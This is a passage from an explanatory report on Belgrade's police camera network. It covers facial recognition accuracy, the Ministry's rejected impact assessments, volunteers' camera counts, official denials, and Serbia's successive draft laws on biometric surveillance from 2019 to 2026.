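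Larger databases also produce more false matches. Suppose that each comparison between a stranger's face and a stored photograph has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. With 1,000 people on a police list, about one passer-by in 1,000 would trigger a false alert. With five million identity photographs, a single search would produce five false matches on average. A higher threshold would reduce that number, but the system would miss more real matches. This matters in Belgrade because the Ministry later planned to compare faces with its database of identity documents.

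Big Brother Watch's figure dates from 2018, so it is weak evidence of how accurate current systems are. It is also an average, so it may not show differences between groups. In their 2021 paper, SHARE staff say that developers have trained much of the software on mostly white and male faces, which leads to more discrimination against women and people who are not white.

A false alert can have serious effects even if an officer soon corrects it. Big Brother Watch found that British police kept photographs of everyone their systems had wrongly matched. Saša Djordjevic of BCSP told SHARE that Serbian media often publish leaked details of police investigations, sometimes with photographs. In February 2017, one newspaper put a football supporter's arrest on its front page the evening before the police announced it. A wrongly identified person could therefore face public suspicion as well as a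 police check.

Improvements in the software weaken the reliability argument but not the privacy argument, because a more accurate system could follow a person through the city more effectively.

### The later assessments

The Ministry sent the Commissioner a revised assessment in April 2020, during the state of emergency over the coronavirus pandemic. According to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the assessment put the total at 8,100 cameras. These included fixed cameras on poles, body cameras, portable devices on the eLTE network and cameras in police vehicles.

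The new text described the intended uses more openly. The system would detect every face in range, and the police would use it for "profiling", which the Ministry did not explain. They could share data with broadly defined "authorised recipients" and would also use facial recognition to protect people's lives and health. SHARE's staff argued that such broad terms would allow arbitrary use.

By October 2020, the Commissioner had rejected this assessment too. He said that the Ministry had still not supplied the required documents and that the police had no legal basis for processing biometric data from cameras in public spaces. A better description of the project could not solve the second problem, because an assessment cannot create a legal basis.

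SHARE's staff have written that the Commissioner must approve an assessment, but the 2019 list only requires the authority to request the Commissioner's opinion before it starts. The Ministry kept installing cameras after both negative opinions. Whether the opinion was binding mattered less for facial recognition, because the police had no legal basis for it either way.

The Ministry prepared another draft in 2022, this time alongside a proposed law on internal affairs. The draft dealt specifically with biometric software in the camera system. Ružić notes that, unlike earlier versions, it identified some significant risks and partly assessed them. The Ministry sent the draft to SHARE on 21 November and discussed it with civil society groups on 30 November. SHARE Fondacija's *Komentari na Nacrt Procene uticaja radnji obrade podataka o ličnosti* (2022), dated 8 December, repeated SHARE's opposition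 to any use of the biometric system.

The Commissioner objected that the system lacked a legal basis, which Parliament could fix by passing a sufficiently precise law. SHARE considered surveillance on this scale disproportionate even with such a law. Ružić, whose position is between the two, thinks that public security and individual rights can be reconciled, but that there is no final answer on whether the police may ever use facial recognition for general surveillance of public spaces.

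## What became of the cameras and of the attempts to legalise facial recognition?

The Ministry kept installing cameras during the dispute over their legality, but told the public little about how many there were. SHARE and volunteers across the city began to count them.

### Counting the cameras

SHARE leads Thousands of Cameras (*Hiljade kamera*), a campaign of citizens, experts and digital rights groups. Its website went online in mid-May 2020 with a map of Belgrade. Anyone who spotted a camera could upload a photo of it with its location, and the campaign verified the reports. By late July the campaign had 689 cameras on the map, according to *SHARE Foundation presents #hiljadekamera* (2020), an article SHARE wrote for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of non-profit groups.

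In the first two months, volunteers found twice as many smart cameras as the police had on their official list, with large differences in several municipalities, including New Belgrade, Zvezdara and Stari Grad. If SHARE compared the list with the same 689 cameras, the police had listed about 345. The list was still an improvement on March 2019, when the Ministry said that no document contained the locations. SHARE's article does not explain the gap. The police may have left cameras out or failed to update the list, or volunteers may have counted some cameras belonging to other owners.

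The campaign's count kept growing. Gomez reported for Euronews, in *Should citizens in Belgrade be concerned by newly installed surveillance cameras?*, that activists had located at least 1,200 smart cameras in Belgrade by 2022. That year SHARE's Andrej Petrovski told RFE/RL that the map showed about 2,000 cameras across Serbia, most of them in Belgrade. Part of this growth may reflect more volunteers rather than more cameras, although RFE/RL also reported that installation continued during the pandemic.

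SHARE used the term "facial recognition cameras" to describe what the 689 devices could do, because no one can tell from a photograph of a camera what software the police run.

The published figures count different things:

| Figure | Date | Area | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | January 2019 | Belgrade | Planned, in the minister's announcement |
| 2,000 | July 2019 | Belgrade | Planned, in a later statement by the minister |
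| 106 | September 2019 | Belgrade | Installed in the first phase, by the Ministry's count |
| 8,100 | April 2020 | Whole project | Probably planned; includes body cameras, portable devices and cameras in vehicles |
| 689 | July 2020 | Belgrade | Located by volunteers |
| At least 1,200 | By 2022 | Belgrade | Located by activists |
| Some 2,000 | 2022 | Serbia | Located by volunteers |
| Some 8,000 | 2022 | Serbia | Planned in one RFE/RL article, bought in another |

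The 8,000 figure has caused the most confusion. RFE/RL wrote in one article of its two-part 2022 report that the government planned to introduce some 8,000 Huawei cameras and had already deployed thousands, and in the other that the authorities had purchased 8,000. Biometric Update's *Serbian data protection authority criticizes alleged facial recognition forensics plan* reported that more than 8,000 cameras were planned for Belgrade alone. All three figures probably come from the Ministry's total of 8,100, which is a poor guide to the number of cameras on Belgrade's streets because it included devices that officers wear or carry.

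According to Biometric Update's *Serbia’s surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit*, a later report by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) gave a similar figure, 8,000, but as a national total that included the cameras of schools, parks and public companies. The report put the number that Huawei had installed in Belgrade at 1,000. Activists had already located 1,200 by 2022, so BIRN may have repeated the number from the original announcement.

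The volunteers' count is the best public evidence of how far the network had spread by 2022, and it is a minimum. It suggests that Belgrade got at least the thousand cameras that Stefanović had promised. It does not show how many the Ministry bought. The total cost is also unknown, though critics told Gomez that it ran to tens of millions of euros.

### Was facial recognition switched on?

The authorities have consistently denied using facial recognition. The Commissioner, Milan Marinović, told Gomez that the government had assured him no such software was in use, because the law did not allow the processing of biometric data. He also said the Ministry had no reason to withhold information about its "Safe City" and "Safe Society" plans. A European Commission spokesperson, Ana Pisonero, said Serbia had put biometric processing "on hold" until it changed its legislation. She was probably referring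 to the plan, although her wording could also mean that the processing had already begun.

The strongest challenge to the denials came after the environmental protests of November and December 2021, when crowds across Serbia opposed a lithium mine planned by the company Rio Tinto. Environmental groups published pictures of what looked like plainclothes police filming the crowd with a handheld Huawei device. Protesters later received more than 1,000 fines for traffic offences such as blocking roads. Some said that no officer had checked their identity at the protest, and their penalty notices cited video footage as the means of identification.

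Marinović inspected the Ministry and concluded that it had not used facial recognition. RFE/RL, which obtained the inspection documents, reported that the device was a Huawei EP 821, a police radio that also takes and transmits photographs and video. The Ministry told the inspectors that the device had no facial recognition function. Charles Rollet, an analyst at the video surveillance publication IPVM, agreed, but pointed out that the police could easily run its pictures through recognition software elsewhere. The Ministry also said it could not establish who the people with the devices were or whether it employed them, which left part of the complaint unresolved.

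RFE/RL's own investigation found no use of facial recognition, at the protests or anywhere else in Serbia. It learned from court records and 254 cases analysed by Civic Initiatives, a legal aid group, that officers had orders to film the protests and identify participants afterwards. In one police station, officers watched the footage and pointed out people they knew. Others searched social media profiles. Some officers testified that they had quotas for how many people to identify. Judges dismissed several cases because the police could not prove that they had told people about the filming, as the law requires.

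These methods support the Ministry's denial, because a police force with working recognition software would have had little reason to sit officers in front of a screen and give them quotas. But the cases also confirm SHARE's fear from 2019 that the police would use video to identify protesters. Tara Petrovic of Civic Initiatives called the practice "low-tech facial recognition".

There are also other reasons to distrust the police. Amnesty International found that the Serbian authorities had used spyware and phone-extraction tools against activists and journalists, a practice SHARE Foundation describes as unlawful. In 2026 SHARE Foundation confirmed that spyware had targeted at least 14 people since the start of the year, including members of the student movement and opposition politicians. These findings make official assurances harder to trust, but they concern phones, not street cameras,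 and do not show that anyone has switched on facial recognition.

The Ministry's denials also cover only the police. At the beginning of 2024, BIRN mapped many institutions that owned surveillance cameras and facial recognition software, according to Biometric Update. Radio Free Europe found that 42 local governments had bought cameras, some capable of facial recognition. Most of the equipment came from the Chinese manufacturers Dahua and Hikvision, not Huawei. Owning such software does not prove that an institution used it, but by then the issue extended beyond the Huawei network.

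### The interest in Griffeye

The police have shown that they want recognition software. In April 2022 BIRN reported, citing the Ministry's procurement requests, that the Ministry had tried in 2021 to buy Analyze DI Pro, a program from the Swedish company Griffeye, and wanted to start using it immediately. The Ministry had not completed a purchase at that point, according to Biometric Update.

Griffeye's program is a tool for investigators. Europol, the EU's police agency, uses it, and US authorities use the company's software in child abuse cases. The company describes the program as a single-user system, so it would not turn the whole camera network into a live identification system. An investigator could still use such a program to search recorded video for a face, and experts told RFE/RL that it could in theory work with Huawei's equipment.

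The attempted purchase is consistent with the Ministry's statement that it had no such software, since a police force that already had it would have had less need to buy it. It also shows the Ministry was willing to buy the software before it had a legal basis for using it. Marinović said using it would be unlawful, but he expected the Ministry to keep trying because no police force "would give up on such things".

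### The 2021 draft law

The Ministry first tried to create a legal basis for facial recognition in the Draft Law on Internal Affairs, published in August 2021 to replace the Law on Police. In its explanatory note, the Ministry said that automatic detection of faces and number plates would help prevent crime and lead to more arrests. The journalists' association Nezavisno udruženje novinara Srbije objected in *Komentari i predlozi Nezavisnog udruženja novinara Srbije na Nacrt ZOUP* that the Ministry gave no data on how well such systems work. The Ministry's 2019 assessment had also lacked this data.

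SHARE argued that the draft would make Serbia the first European country with permanent, indiscriminate biometric surveillance of public spaces. According to SHARE Foundation's *Total surveillance law proposed in Serbia*, the Ministry had neither shown why it needed to treat all residents as potential criminals nor assessed the effects on journalists, activists and vulnerable groups. SHARE demanded a moratorium, and EDRi wrote to the government that the provisions were incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield, a French Green member of the European Parliament, warned in ANSA's *Serbia:NGO, concerns for law leading to 'total surveillance'* (2021) that the draft could give the government a legal basis for using the Huawei cameras for such surveillance.

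The interior minister withdrew the draft in September 2021. SHARE Foundation welcomed the decision in *Draft withdrawal a step towards moratorium on biometric surveillance* and repeated the demand for a moratorium. The government did not declare one, but the Ministry held seven consultation meetings with SHARE, other civil society groups and academics between 30 September 2021 and 30 November 2022. SHARE's *Biometrics again in the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* lists the topics, which included how the cameras work, data protection and two drafts of a new impact assessment. The Ministry accepted some of SHARE's comments on the assessment, but SHARE considered the essential problems unsolved.

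Marinović took part in the work on a legal framework and had a narrower demand than SHARE. He told RFE/RL that the police have one database of missing people and criminals and another of ordinary citizens with identity documents. He wanted the law to keep the two apart and strictly limit access to the second. SHARE did not believe any such safeguard would be enough. Petrovski said that abuse "isn't preventable" in a country where officials had not answered for past abuses.

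### The December 2022 draft law

The Ministry published a second draft in December 2022, together with a draft law on police data and records. Article 44 defined the surveillance system as a set of fixed and mobile cameras with analytical software, parts of which would process biometric data. This account relies on SHARE Foundation's *What are the provisions of new policing draft laws*, which describes the drafts and the accompanying impact assessment.

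The software would detect faces as the cameras recorded and extract biometric data from the captured pictures. The system would store these face images separately from the video, for no more than 72 hours. An officer could then search them in two ways:

- An automated search would run live, and the police would have to limit it to particular places or particular people.
- A semi-automated search would look back through stored data, either to identify an unknown person with the help of other Ministry databases or to trace the movements of someone already identified.

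Officers could use the software to find a missing victim or the perpetrator of an offence that the state prosecutes on its own initiative. That category covers most crimes in Serbia, including less serious ones.

SHARE mainly objected that these limits applied to searching the data and not to collecting it. The system would process the face of every passer-by before the police suspected anyone, and without a court order. The 72-hour limit would reduce the harm, but less so if the police kept the video for longer, because they could extract the same faces from it again. In Biometric Update's *Serbian rights group warns of implications in biometric surveillance act*, SHARE also cited the lack of a proper test of necessity and proportionality, and a history of abuse and mistrust. Bojan Elek of BCSP said the law would produce a police force tailored to the ruling party.

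The Professional Association of the Police welcomed the draft, warned against giving the law "political connotations" and pointed out that EU countries had long been debating facial recognition. The EU comparison is weak support, because much of that debate was about whether to ban the technology. A better argument for the draft is that it was meant to supply what the Commissioner had found missing. It specified purposes, types of search and a storage period, none of which the existing police laws specify for facial recognition. This would have made the system easier to defend as lawful, but would not have answered SHARE's argument that mass collection is disproportionate.

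The government withdrew the draft on 26 December 2022, five days before the public discussion was due to end. It promised "broad consultations" to clear up doubts about the law, according to SHARE Foundation's *Round two of the battle against mass biometric surveillance*. SHARE's lawyer Ana Martinović later attributed the campaign's success partly to timing. In European AI Fund's *Interview with Ana Martinović from the SHARE foundation*, she said the EU was negotiating its AI Act at the same time, so officials and members of the European Parliament were already deeply involved in the subject. She also credited EDRi's support in Brussels and the volunteers who mapped the cameras.

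### The draft laws of 2026

The Ministry published a third Draft Law on Internal Affairs in April 2026. A working group made up only of Ministry staff had written it, and the public debate lasted from 3 to 24 April. Serbia had promised the EU a new police law in return for funding, with a final deadline in June. The National Convention on the European Union's *Joint Comments on the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2026), written by civil society groups that follow Serbia's accession talks, criticised the short debate on a text of nearly 300 articles.

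This time the Ministry left facial recognition out of the main provision on cameras. Article 57, which BCSP's *Komentar BCBP na Nacrt zakona o unutrasnjim poslovima* (2026) reproduces, lets the police use cameras to watch, record and photograph people and events, recognise number plates and detect offences. In comments on the companion draft law on police data, BCSP praised the Ministry for removing the biometric surveillance provisions that had caused the most dispute in 2022.

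The omission is a real change, but it does not ban facial recognition. Under current law the police need a specific legal basis for biometric processing, and a text that does not mention faces hardly provides one. The police laws in force are as vague about biometric data as before. Pisarić (2026), in *Personal Data Processing by the Police in Serbia*, notes that Parliament should have brought them into line with the Law on Personal Data Protection by the end of 2020 but has not.

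Article 57 would also widen ordinary surveillance. The police could use the cameras of other public bodies, organisations and companies, which matters more now that so many local governments have bought their own. The police would have to keep recordings for at least 30 days, and the article sets no maximum. BCSP proposed making 30 days the maximum instead. The police would normally have to put up a notice or announce the surveillance publicly.

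The Ministry published its report on the debate on 12 May, without a revised draft. It is unclear whether Parliament has since adopted the law. New cameras have continued to appear. In August, 021.rs' *Ako vozite kroz Beograd, da znate* (2026) reported a system of 30 traffic cameras in Belgrade that record speeding and drivers' phone use.

An explicit ban may come from a different law. On 30 July 2026 the Ministry of Justice published a draft Law on Personal Data Protection that would replace the 2018 law and has 175 articles, up from 102. In 2018 the same ministry argued for leaving video surveillance out. The lawyer Petar Mijatovic writes in *Serbia's draft Personal Data Protection Law* that the new draft has detailed rules on cameras in business premises, residential buildings and public areas, and a six-month limit on keeping footage. High-risk AI systems would need an impact assessment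 and an opinion from the Commissioner.

The draft would also prohibit remote, mass and indiscriminate biometric identification through video surveillance, according to *Serbia’s Draft Personal Data Protection Law*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy compliance services. The draft puts police processing in a separate part, where the general rules apply only secondarily, so a ban in the general part might not fully apply to the Belgrade cameras. The police could also argue that a live search for ten wanted people is targeted rather than "mass" or "indiscriminate", although the software would have to scan everyone in the street to find them. SHARE has opposed any biometric surveillance of public spaces since 2019, so a ban with such an exception would meet only part of its demand.

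The Ministry of Justice published the draft on 30 July, and the public consultation ran until 10 September. Marinović had called for a new data protection law shortly before the draft appeared, but the broadcaster RTS reported that his seven-year term was due to end on 26 July.
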